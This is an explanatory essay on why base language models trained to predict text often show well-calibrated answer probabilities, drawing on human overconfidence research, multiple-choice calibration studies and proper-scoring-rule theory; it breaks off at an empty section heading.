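# How a model trained to imitate human text can be better calibrated than the humans who wrote it

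## What calibration means, and why the result is surprising

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and the same holds for other probabilities. Meteorologists and psychologists studied calibration in people through much of the twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same measure to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

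A language model spends the first and largest part of its training learning to predict what people write. At the end of that stage, the probabilities it gives to answers often match fairly closely how often those answers are right. This is surprising because people in experiments tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and one might expect the model to pick up the same fault.

### Calibration and accuracy

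Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each give a probability of rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them.

| Forecaster | Probability of rain given | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| Ann | 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 |
| Ben | 5% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 15 points |
| Ben | 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| Carla | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

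Ann is calibrated. Ben tells wet days from dry ones as well as she does, but his numbers are too extreme. When he is 95% sure of rain or of a dry day, he is right only 80% of the time. He is overconfident, because his confidence exceeds the rate at which he is right. If he had answered 40% and 60% instead, he would have been underconfident. Carla is as well calibrated as Ann, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The blogger dynomight (2023) gives an extreme example in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, in which two people predict the tosses of a fair coin. One always says 50%, the other always says 0% or 100% and is always right, and both are perfectly calibrated.

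A common way to score forecasts on both counts is the Brier score: take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Ann scores 0.16, Ben 0.1825 and Carla 0.25, so Ben's overconfident forecasts still beat Carla's calibrated ones. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, set out how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. In the simple case of yes-or-no events:

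$$\text{Brier} = \bar c(1-\bar c) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t\,(r_t-\bar c_t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t\,(\bar c_t-\bar c)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_t$ the number that used the probability $r_t$, $\bar c_t$ the share of those that came true, and $\bar c$ the share of all events that happened. The first term is the uncertainty of the events, which is 0.25 for all three forecasters. The middle term measures miscalibration and is 0 for Ann and Carla and 0.0225 for Ben. The last term, resolution, rewards a forecaster for sorting events into groups that happen at different rates, and is 0.09 for Ann and Ben and 0 for Carla.

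Researchers show calibration with a reliability diagram, which psychologists call a calibration curve. They sort many forecasts with known outcomes into bins, such as 60% to 69%, and plot the share that came true in each bin against the bin's average forecast. The points all lie on the diagonal when calibration is perfect and fall below it when forecasters are overconfident about their chosen answers.

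A single number, the calibration error, condenses the diagram into the average gap between confidence and outcome, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\lvert r_t-\bar c_t\rvert$$

Ben's is 0.15. Some researchers replace the bins with a smoothed curve, but the idea is the same. The psychologists Adams and Adams used this formula in 1961. The number doesn't show the direction of the error, so an overconfident and an underconfident forecaster can get the same value. It is also noisy in small samples. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention simulations of a forecaster who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that she would look perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half.

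### What a language model learns to predict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjusts it to give slightly more probability to the token that actually follows. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text, so if it is given the start of an argument on a forum, it will write more of the argument.

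Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for completing tasks. The puzzle is mainly about base models, because they learned everything by predicting existing text.

A researcher can get a forecast from a base model by writing a quiz question with options (a) and (b), adding the word "Answer:", and looking at the next-token probabilities. The model might give 0.7 to "b", 0.2 to "a", and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. With thousands of such questions, the researcher can draw the same diagram as for a weather forecaster, and for base models the points often lie close to the diagonal.

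### How well people judge their own knowledge

Most laboratory studies of confidence use general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The participant picks an answer and gives the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. In a study by Hazard and Peterson, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 40 members of the US armed forces answered 50 such questions and were substantially overconfident. A repeat with 19 employees of a research institute gave similar results, as did a British study with students and different questions.

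The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on how difficult the task is. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches, or whether a stock would be up or down in three weeks, participants did no better than chance (53% and 47% correct), and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. On easy tasks, people can be underconfident. In a 1962 study by Oskamp, students and clinical psychologists judged whether each of 200 personality-test profiles came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. The undergraduates were right 70% of the time in their first session, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, all the groups were underconfident, with 87% correct and an average confidence of 83%.

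Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People adjust their confidence for difficulty, but not enough. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, average confidence had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy, but it ranged only from 65% to 86% while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%.

People do worse when they have to put a range around a number, such as the length of a river. According to the same review, when people gave ranges that should have missed only 2% of the true values, the ranges missed 20% to 50%. More recently, Soll, Palley and colleagues wrote in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges people hold with 90% confidence contain the truth as little as half the time.

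Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three mistakes that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, whatever the belief is. Someone who is certain they failed an exam but actually passed is overprecise, even though they underestimated their result.

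To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, divided equally among easy, medium and hard. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payment rule made honest probabilities the most profitable to report. After hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but placed themselves too low relative to others. After easy quizzes, they underestimated their score slightly and placed themselves too high. Moore and Healy explain this as sensible guessing under poor information. A student who expected about 5 out of 10 and has only a vague sense of how the quiz went will guess somewhere between the two, and will rely even more on the initial expectation when guessing a stranger's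 score.

Overprecision did not reverse in this way. Confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. Students were 90.5% confident in their ranges on average, but the ranges contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The mismatch was largest before the quiz, when 55.1% of the ranges contained the score, and much smaller just after it, when 85.6% did. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to predict when overprecision will occur. Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence closest to the puzzle about language models, which concerns how much probability goes to an answer. Moore and Healy point out that the usual two-choice experiment can't isolate it, because being too sure of an answer there is the same as overestimating one's performance on that question.

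Some people are well calibrated. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by confidence. Of those he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those marked "normal" and 78.7% of those marked "doubtful". Lichtenstein and colleagues plot more than 16,800 of the US Weather Bureau's 1967 and 1968 rain forecasts for the hours just ahead, and these were off by only 3 percentage points on average. Murphy credited years of practice with probabilities. Earlier groups of forecasters had almost uniformly overestimated the chance of rain, perhaps because the public minds unexpected rain more than a forecast of rain that doesn't come.

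Practice can't be the whole explanation of good calibration. In 1975 Fischhoff and Beyth published forecasts by 150 Israeli students of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. The students had no training and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet their calibration curve ran close to the diagonal, apart from some deviations at 0%, 70% and 100%. The reviewers had no explanation for this result.

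### Whether the questions create the effect

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argued that much of the overconfidence in quiz studies comes from how experimenters choose their questions. For example, quiz writers like to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north because almost everyone wrongly answers New York.

Their theory is that people who don't know an answer rely on cues. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger may recall that only one has a football team in the top division. Among large West German cities, the one with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs where this cue applied. A person who has learned this from experience will be about 90% confident, and will be right about 90% of the time on pairs drawn at random. If an experimenter deliberately chooses pairs where the cue misleads, the same well-founded confidence will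 look like overconfidence.

They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. One set of questions was an ordinary 50-item quiz. The other consisted of all 300 pairings of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants. On the quiz, the students were right 52.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 66.7%. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right 72.4% of the time on the quiz and 90.8% of the time on the city pairs. Random drawing therefore removed most, but not all, of the error at the top of the scale.

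Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the randomly drawn questions were easier. People show little overconfidence on easy questions, so its disappearance would not show that the way the experimenter chose the questions mattered. Juslin, Winman and Olsson responded in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) with a quantitative review of two-choice studies, and found that difficulty could not fully explain the difference between random and hand-picked questions.

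Juslin and colleagues also challenged the hard-easy effect itself on statistical grounds. If people's confidence and true accuracy are both 75%, luck will still give some of them 80% on a short test and others 70%. The lucky ones then look 5 points underconfident on an "easy" test and the unlucky ones 5 points overconfident on a "hard" one, although nobody has misjudged anything. The limits of the confidence scale add to the effect, because no one can report less than 50% or more than 100%, so careless answers near either end can stray in only one direction. After the researchers corrected for both problems, the hard-easy effect nearly vanished, and they found very little support for a built-in mental bias toward overconfidence in such data. Juslin had taken a side in the dispute by proposing a theory of the same family as Gigerenzer's, but the arithmetic behind these artefacts doesn't depend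 on his position.

The claim that people are overconfident holds for difficult or deceptive questions, and for the ranges people give around numbers, which the review of two-choice quizzes does not cover. It is weak for questions drawn at random from a field that people know. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) accepts that under certain conditions only 60% of the answers people hold with 80% confidence are true, and asks when this shows that they are being irrational. The puzzle about language models doesn't depend much on whether the writers are irrational, as long as there is a mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy for a model to copy.

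### The puzzle as an argument

Put as an argument, the expectation that language models will be overconfident looks like this:

1. Writers are overconfident.
2. Their text carries that overconfidence.
3. A model that predicts text well reproduces what the text carries.
4. So the model's confidence will be too high.

The experiments on people support the claim about writers, with the qualifications above, but they give much less support to the claim about text. Participants gave a number because someone asked for one, whereas most people who write about absinthe just write that it is a liqueur. It is far from obvious what overconfidence looks like in prose without numbers, or whether a reader could measure it. The claim about prediction seems the safest, since it is close to a description of what base models are for. Yet the conclusion conflicts with what researchers have measured in base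 models.

This puzzle came up on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, in the comments on a post in which dynomight found OpenAI's GPT-4 overconfident on 5,000 prediction-market questions. Tao Lin commented that chat models are poorly calibrated at prediction, while base models are in some cases perfectly calibrated. dynomight supposed that training to predict the next token would explain this and called the idea "quite intuitive".

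Another commenter, Sune, did not find it intuitive. Sune could see why a model might be calibrated if it continued a story many times and you counted the share of continuations in which an event happens. But for a probability that the model writes down to be right, it seems that the predictions in the training text would already have to be well calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely. This argument convinced dynomight. A third participant, justinpombrio, asked: "baseline GPT-4 is mimicking humans, so why is it well calibrated?" If people habitually rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, justinpombrio added, the model would round too, which would limit its calibration.

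### Three questions inside the argument

In the conclusion, "the model's confidence" can refer to several quantities, and the conclusion can be true of some and false of others.

The ambiguity arises partly because a model's confidence can be measured in different ways. The *answer probability* is the probability that a model gives to the token for an answer, such as the "b" for liqueur. This works when the question comes with options. For an open question ("What is absinthe?"), a researcher can instead sample, say, twenty answers and group them by meaning. If fourteen of them amount to "a strong alcoholic drink", the model's *semantic confidence* is 70%. Or the researcher can ask the model how sure it is and take its written reply, "90%" or "I'm fairly certain", as its *stated confidence*. The three can disagree within a single model, and stated confidence often behaves differently from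 the other two. The participants on LessWrong did not all have the same measure in mind. Sune meant a written number, which is what dynomight had asked GPT-4 for, while a commenter called cartgr wondered why dynomight hadn't used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no".

Calibration also depends on which event the confidence is about. After every 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues had their students estimate how many they had answered correctly. On the quiz questions, the students were overconfident about individual answers, but their estimates of the total were off by only about one on average. On the random city pairs, they were close to the mark when fully certain of a single answer, but guessed their totals about nine too low. The same person can be well calibrated about a total and badly calibrated about the items that make it up, or the reverse. With a base model, the probability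 on "b" is, taken literally, about which letter comes next in a text of this kind. This is a different event from absinthe being a liqueur. It is also different from a free answer meaning "liqueur", since the model may spread its probability over "liqueur", "spirit" and "drink" without being in any doubt about the substance.

A model's probabilities can be compared with the text or with the truth. A model has *calibration to the text* if its probabilities match how often the text continues that way, so tokens it gives 80% come next about 80% of the time. It has *calibration to the truth* if its probabilities match how often the answer is correct. Suppose that for each of a large number of questions, 80% of the passages that answer it give one answer and 20% give another, and that a model matches those shares exactly. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the text, but its calibration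 to the truth depends on how often the majority answer is right. The model is overconfident if the majority answer is right on 60% of these questions, and underconfident if it is right on 95%.

A model can likewise copy writers' stated confidence perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose writers put "I'm 90% sure" in front of claims that are right 70% of the time. A model that uses the phrase just as often, before the same sorts of claim, predicts the text perfectly but is overconfident by 20 percentage points. justinpombrio raised this objection to the argument from next-token training, pointing out that a model's tokens can be well calibrated "relative to text" without its answers being well calibrated. Sune's storytelling case also depends on how well the text matches the world. Sune acknowledged that counting story endings gives good forecasts only if the details in the prompt are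 representative and the stories in the training data don't favour one kind of ending over another.

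## How well calibrated base models are

Multiple-choice tests provide the most direct evidence on whether base models are calibrated to the truth, because researchers can check a model's answer probabilities against an answer key.

### Anthropic's 2022 study

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave such tests to four base models that their company, Anthropic, had trained. The models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; LogiQA, a set of logic problems; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. A typical prompt began with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", listed Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson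 as choices A to C, and ended with "Answer:".

The largest model's calibration curves ran close to the diagonal. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size. It was usually good even when the prompt contained only the question (a zero-shot prompt), and it got better when the prompt began with five solved examples picked at random from the same test (a few-shot prompt).

A model can be well calibrated without knowing most of the answers. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error. LogiQA was hard for all the models, but the large ones were well calibrated on it, because they gave lower probabilities to answers that were more likely to be wrong.

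Calibration was worse with BIG-Bench's default question format. This format lists the options without letters, and the model has to write out the whole answer.

### Judging whether an answer is true

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge a single answer without seeing alternatives. They presented each BIG-Bench question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this test too, except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

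They then applied the same test to the model's own answers. The model answered an open question, and the researchers pasted its answer into a second prompt and asked whether it was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to the letter for "true". It is the probability of a single token, even when the answer being judged is a sentence or a computer program. The questions included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (the GSM8k set), programming exercises, and passages with a missing last word (the Lambada set).

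With 20 solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them.

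Some of the good calibration curves in this test mean very little. The smaller models got nearly every programming and mathematics problem wrong, so they could be well calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

### Where calibration failed

Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It tended to sit near 50%, and on arithmetic almost all answers got more than 50%, whether or not they were correct. The 52-billion-parameter model still gave noticeably higher values to correct answers, so the values helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones even though they were poor estimates of the probability of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble judging its own answers because they are the ones it already rates as plausible. In support, they found that models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than their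 own.

Accuracy and calibration also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option in the multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even the largest model gave this option too little probability, and putting 5 or 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't fix the problem.

Before the model had proposed any answer, the study also tried to estimate the probability that it would answer correctly. This estimate is called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model's own answers were correct. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, and if 20 were correct, the target was in effect 67%. P(IK) therefore comes from a step the base model never went through, training on right and wrong answers.

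On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. It also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) increased from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

On other kinds of task, P(IK) was often badly calibrated and mostly too low. On Lambada it was low for every passage. Training on Lambada, arithmetic and programming as well as trivia solved that problem, but on GSM8k, which was still new to the model, the estimates went from mostly too low to too high.

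Part of P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models that had been trained on different texts. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly, compared with 41% on questions that only the second answered correctly. The second model's average was higher by a similar amount on the questions that only it answered correctly. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

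### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Two years earlier, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that language models' probabilities were clearly not well calibrated on question answering. They tested T5 and BART, which learn by restoring damaged text, and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next token. On a mixture of multiple-choice tests, the 3-billion-parameter T5 was right 31% of the time and had a calibration error of 23 percentage points. GPT-2 and BART did about as badly. On the questions now known as MMLU, T5 was right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, and its calibration error was 25 points. Its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1.

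These models were much weaker than Anthropic's largest one. Jiang and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 were usually better calibrated, which agrees with the trend in the Anthropic study.

The two studies also measured different probabilities. Jiang and colleagues used the probability of an option's full wording, rescaled so that the options added up to 100%. This makes the confidence depend on how the option is phrased. In one question about a person who had practised for months for a driving exam, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. Anthropic avoided this problem by using the probability of the option's letter. Because the studies differ in both models and format, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference in results, but Anthropic found that both model size and format matter.

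The effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, on calibration varies. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a version of T5 on question answering raised accuracy on the mixed tests from 31% to 77% and reduced the calibration error from 23 to 9.5 points. On the MMLU questions, it reduced the error only from 25 to 22 points.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give a more pessimistic account of fine-tuning in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained two small models, RoBERTa-base and T5-base, to classify texts, for example by topic or by whether a film review was positive. As training went on, accuracy levelled off but confidence kept rising, for wrong answers as well as right ones. After learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, T5 was right 86.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. On harder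 examples of the same task, it was right 31% of the time, but its average confidence was still 86%.

Chen and colleagues saw a conflict between their results and the finding that larger models are better calibrated on BIG-Bench. They explain that accuracy on BIG-Bench still had a lot of room to grow, so larger models could gain both accuracy and confidence. Once accuracy can't rise any further, a larger model gains only confidence. This is plausible for the classifiers they trained, but a base model that answers exam questions hasn't been trained on that task.

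They also argue that earlier work overlooked how confident models are when they are wrong. High confidence in wrong answers is undesirable, but it doesn't prove miscalibration. Ann, the forecaster in the earlier example, is perfectly calibrated even though she is 80% sure every day, including the days she is wrong.

### Recent open models

More recent measurements on models that anyone can download mostly support the Anthropic result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU questions, using lettered options and no solved examples in the prompt.

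| Model | Accuracy of base model | Calibration error of base model | Calibration error after post-training, in chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
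| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

The B stands for billions of parameters. Every base model was better calibrated than its post-trained version. *BaseCal* (2026) exploits this difference by using signals from a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

The benefit of size is less clear in these results than in Anthropic's. The larger Llama and Qwen models had slightly lower calibration error than the smaller ones, but the larger Gemma model had higher calibration error despite being much more accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measures the calibration of whole answers by their meaning, found good calibration even in base models with a billion parameters or fewer.

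Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted all four answer options, so the errors in the table look smaller than they would under the more common method, which counts only the option with the highest probability. Suppose a model always gives its top option 80%, splits the remaining 20% equally among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. The top option's probability is 10 points too high, and the others are each 3.3 points too low. The average gap over all four is 5 points, half the gap for the top option. If the models in the table behave like this, their errors of 4 to 10 points correspond to roughly 8 to 21 points for their top options.

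The same researchers measured P(True) by asking about each of the four options in turn. The base models' errors ranged from 2 to 19 points. The small Gemma model had the lowest error, but its Brier score was 0.188. A model that gave every option a 25% chance of being true would score 0.1875, so the small Gemma was calibrated the way Carla was, with almost no ability to tell true from false. The large Llama model had nearly as small an error, 2.7 points, but its Brier score was 0.099, so it did separate correct options from incorrect ones.

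A base model that is well calibrated on MMLU can be poorly calibrated on other tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests by what the user wants, without solved examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a calibration error of almost 40 points on this task, compared with under 7 on MMLU. Two Qwen2.5 base models had errors of 17 and 22 points, and post-training reduced both to less than 9. Of eight pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained version was worse calibrated in five and better in three. The evidence that base models are well calibrated is therefore strongest for exam-style questions with lettered options.

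### Calibration during pretraining

Researchers can also check calibration to the text during a base model's training. For every token, training imposes a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model's entropy is the average penalty implied by its own probabilities.

For example, take a model that always gives one token 90% and another 10%. Using natural logarithms, it should expect an average penalty of

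$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33.$$

If the likelier token actually comes next only 70% of the time, the average penalty is

$$-0.7\ln 0.9-0.3\ln 0.1\approx 0.76.$$

An overconfident model pays more than its own probabilities predict.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the two quantities over about two million tokens per model. They were equal on average at the end of training for OLMo 2, a family of open base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and already matched at the end of the first of its two training stages. They were also equal for eight Pythia models, the smallest of which has only 70 million parameters.

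An equal average is weaker than full calibration, because overconfidence on some tokens can cancel underconfidence on others. The researchers also tested the Pythia models on text from their training data, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated they are on new text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives some evidence about new text in a much simpler setting, using models trained on artificial text generated by fixed grammatical rules. On test data, the models' calibration error for individual tokens fell as training went on.

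These results measure only calibration to the text. The multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring calibration to the truth, but they too use answer keys written by people. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say". If the accepted answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives that answer is still marked correct.

### Whether base models are better calibrated than people

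The claim that base models are better calibrated than people rests on comparing separate studies of people and models. I found no study that tests it directly by giving both the same questions and comparing people's confidence in their answers with the model's answer probabilities.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) came closest, and found that people were generally better calibrated than the models. Seventeen teams of experienced players and three language models took part in live trivia competitions. Each of the 243 questions was a series of clues that became easier, and a team could interrupt with an answer whenever it felt confident enough. The models tended to interrupt with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often.

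Accuracy alone doesn't explain this difference. For most of each question, the best models were more accurate than three quarters of the human players. In a separate survey, players who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to interrupt on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%.

However, all six models that Sung and colleagues analysed had been through post-training, so the study isn't evidence about base models. The human players also gave no probabilities and only decided when to interrupt. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and they rewrote clues until it guessed wrong on all but the last one or two. Their instructions encouraged clues that led it to confident mistakes. Gigerenzer and colleagues had objected that misleading quiz questions make people look overconfident, and these questions can make models look overconfident for the same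 reason.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the answer probabilities of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, with how confident people are in the models' answers. The comparison doesn't include the participants' confidence in their own answers.

Without a direct test, we can only compare numbers from different experiments. On Gigerenzer's ordinary quiz, the Konstanz students' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 points. The base models' errors on MMLU were 4 to 10 points, or 8 to 21 points after the rough conversion to chosen answers. The models look better calibrated than the students by the first measure, but the students' 14 points falls within the second range. The students also answered different questions, with two options each where the models had four.

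The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts were off by about 3 points, less than any base model's error in the table. Base models may well be better calibrated than an ordinary person on a hard quiz, but there is little reason to think they beat experts who have practised with probabilities in their own field.

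## Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

A model that predicts text well reproduces whatever the text contains, as the argument for overconfident models assumes. But training compares the model's probabilities only with the tokens that writers wrote, and the token that states an answer usually doesn't show how certain the writer was. The model can instead learn from the answers how often each one occurs.

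### Why accurate probabilities give the lowest loss

The earlier example of log loss had a token that follows 70% of the time and a model that gives it 90%. The average penalty was 0.76 nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that gives the same token 70% pays less:

$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3\approx 0.61.$$

| Probability the model gives | Average log loss | Excess over the minimum |
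| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.78 |

No prediction does better than 70%. For a predicted probability $q$, the average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q),\qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-0.7}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so any step towards 0.7 lowers the loss. The same holds for frequencies other than 70%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example.

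In this case, overconfidence by 20 points adds about twice as much to the average loss as underconfidence by 20 points. Extreme overconfidence adds far more, because a model that gives a token 99% probability incurs a loss of at least 4.6 nats each time a different token follows. A model whose token probabilities were as inflated as people's confidence on a hard quiz would incur extra loss throughout training.

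A perfect predictor would therefore give each token its true frequency in each context. Real models fall far short of that. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so models can't learn these frequencies just by counting. We need a further explanation for why real models are calibrated.

### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training on a proper score is not, in general, enough to make a model calibrated. Many people believe that it is, and the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, makes this claim about logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data.

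The counterexample has a single input. Half of the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The best forecast is therefore 0% below −1, where every case is a no, 50% between −1 and 1, where the two are equally common, and 100% above 1, where every case is a yes. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, which keeps rising between −1 and 1 and is far above 50% just below 1, where yes and no are still equally common. It could have forecast 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the rising curve has a lower log loss because it puts most yes cases above 50% and most no cases below it.

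A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for changing its forecasts without looking at the questions, such as turning every 90% into 70%, can lower its average loss. This holds for any strictly proper score, meaning one where expected loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability.

If the model is calibrated, the events it gives 90% happen 90% of the time. Because the score is proper, 90% is already the best number for that group, and the same is true of every other group. If the model is not calibrated, and the events it gives 90% happen only 70% of the time, the editor can change 90% to 70% and lower the loss by an average of 0.15 nats per event. Similarly, an editor could lower the Brier score of Ben, the overconfident weather forecaster, from 0.1825 to Ann's 0.16 by changing his 95% to 80% and his 5% to 20%. Carla, who always said 50%, was already calibrated,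 so no editor could improve her score.

A neural network can't carry out every conceivable edit, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle edits, in which similar forecasts undergo similar changes. They define the post-processing gap as the largest drop in average loss that a gentle edit can achieve. For the squared penalty behind the Brier score, they prove that

$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2\le\text{post-processing gap}.$$

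The smooth calibration error measures miscalibration without sorting forecasts into bins, as the ordinary calibration error requires. It is the largest average of (outcome − forecast) × $\eta$(forecast) over all functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the forecast does. If no gentle edit can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, this error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if a gentle edit would lower the loss a lot, the model can't be close to calibrated. A similar result holds for log loss.

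The argument for applying the theorem to real models is informal. A deep network could carry out a gentle edit with a few extra layers, or with small changes to the layers it has. If such an edit would easily improve its predictions, more training would probably have found it. A model trained until the easy improvements ran out should therefore be calibrated, even if it still predicts much worse than a perfect model. Logistic regression can't change the shape of its curve in this way, so it can't make the same improvement.

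The easy gains also have to be the same on new data as on the training data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small collections of pictures almost perfectly, but their loss on those pictures was a poor guide to their loss on new ones, and they were poorly calibrated. Many language models go through their training text only about once, so their losses on training text and new text are nearly equal. A gap between training loss and loss on new data may also explain why the small text classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained kept growing more confident after their accuracy had levelled off.

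The theorem covers only yes-or-no events, while a language model assigns probabilities across a whole vocabulary. It also describes only the average over all the text. A model could be overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history and still count as calibrated, because the imaginary editor sees the model's probabilities but not the subject.

### What the model's uncertainty measures

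A sentence records its writer's answer but not the probability the writer assigned to it. Suppose that 70 of 100 writers call absinthe a liqueur and 30 call it a precious stone. Their sentences look the same whether each writer was guessing or certain. A model that can't tell which answer a given writer will give gets the lowest loss by assigning "liqueur" a probability of 70%. If all 100 writers were certain, they would be overconfident by 30 points as a group, since they were 100% confident and only 70% were right, but the model would still assign 70%.

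The model can also be much less certain than a writer who is right. The author of a detective novel knows who the murderer is, but a model given the text up to the last chapter may assign the butler a 40% probability, because four in ten novels that begin like this one end with the butler's arrest. The 40% reflects how well the model can predict the author's words, not how certain the author is.

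The weak step in the original argument is therefore the claim that text conveys overconfidence. A phrase such as "I'm 90% sure" does, but an answer on its own doesn't.

### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

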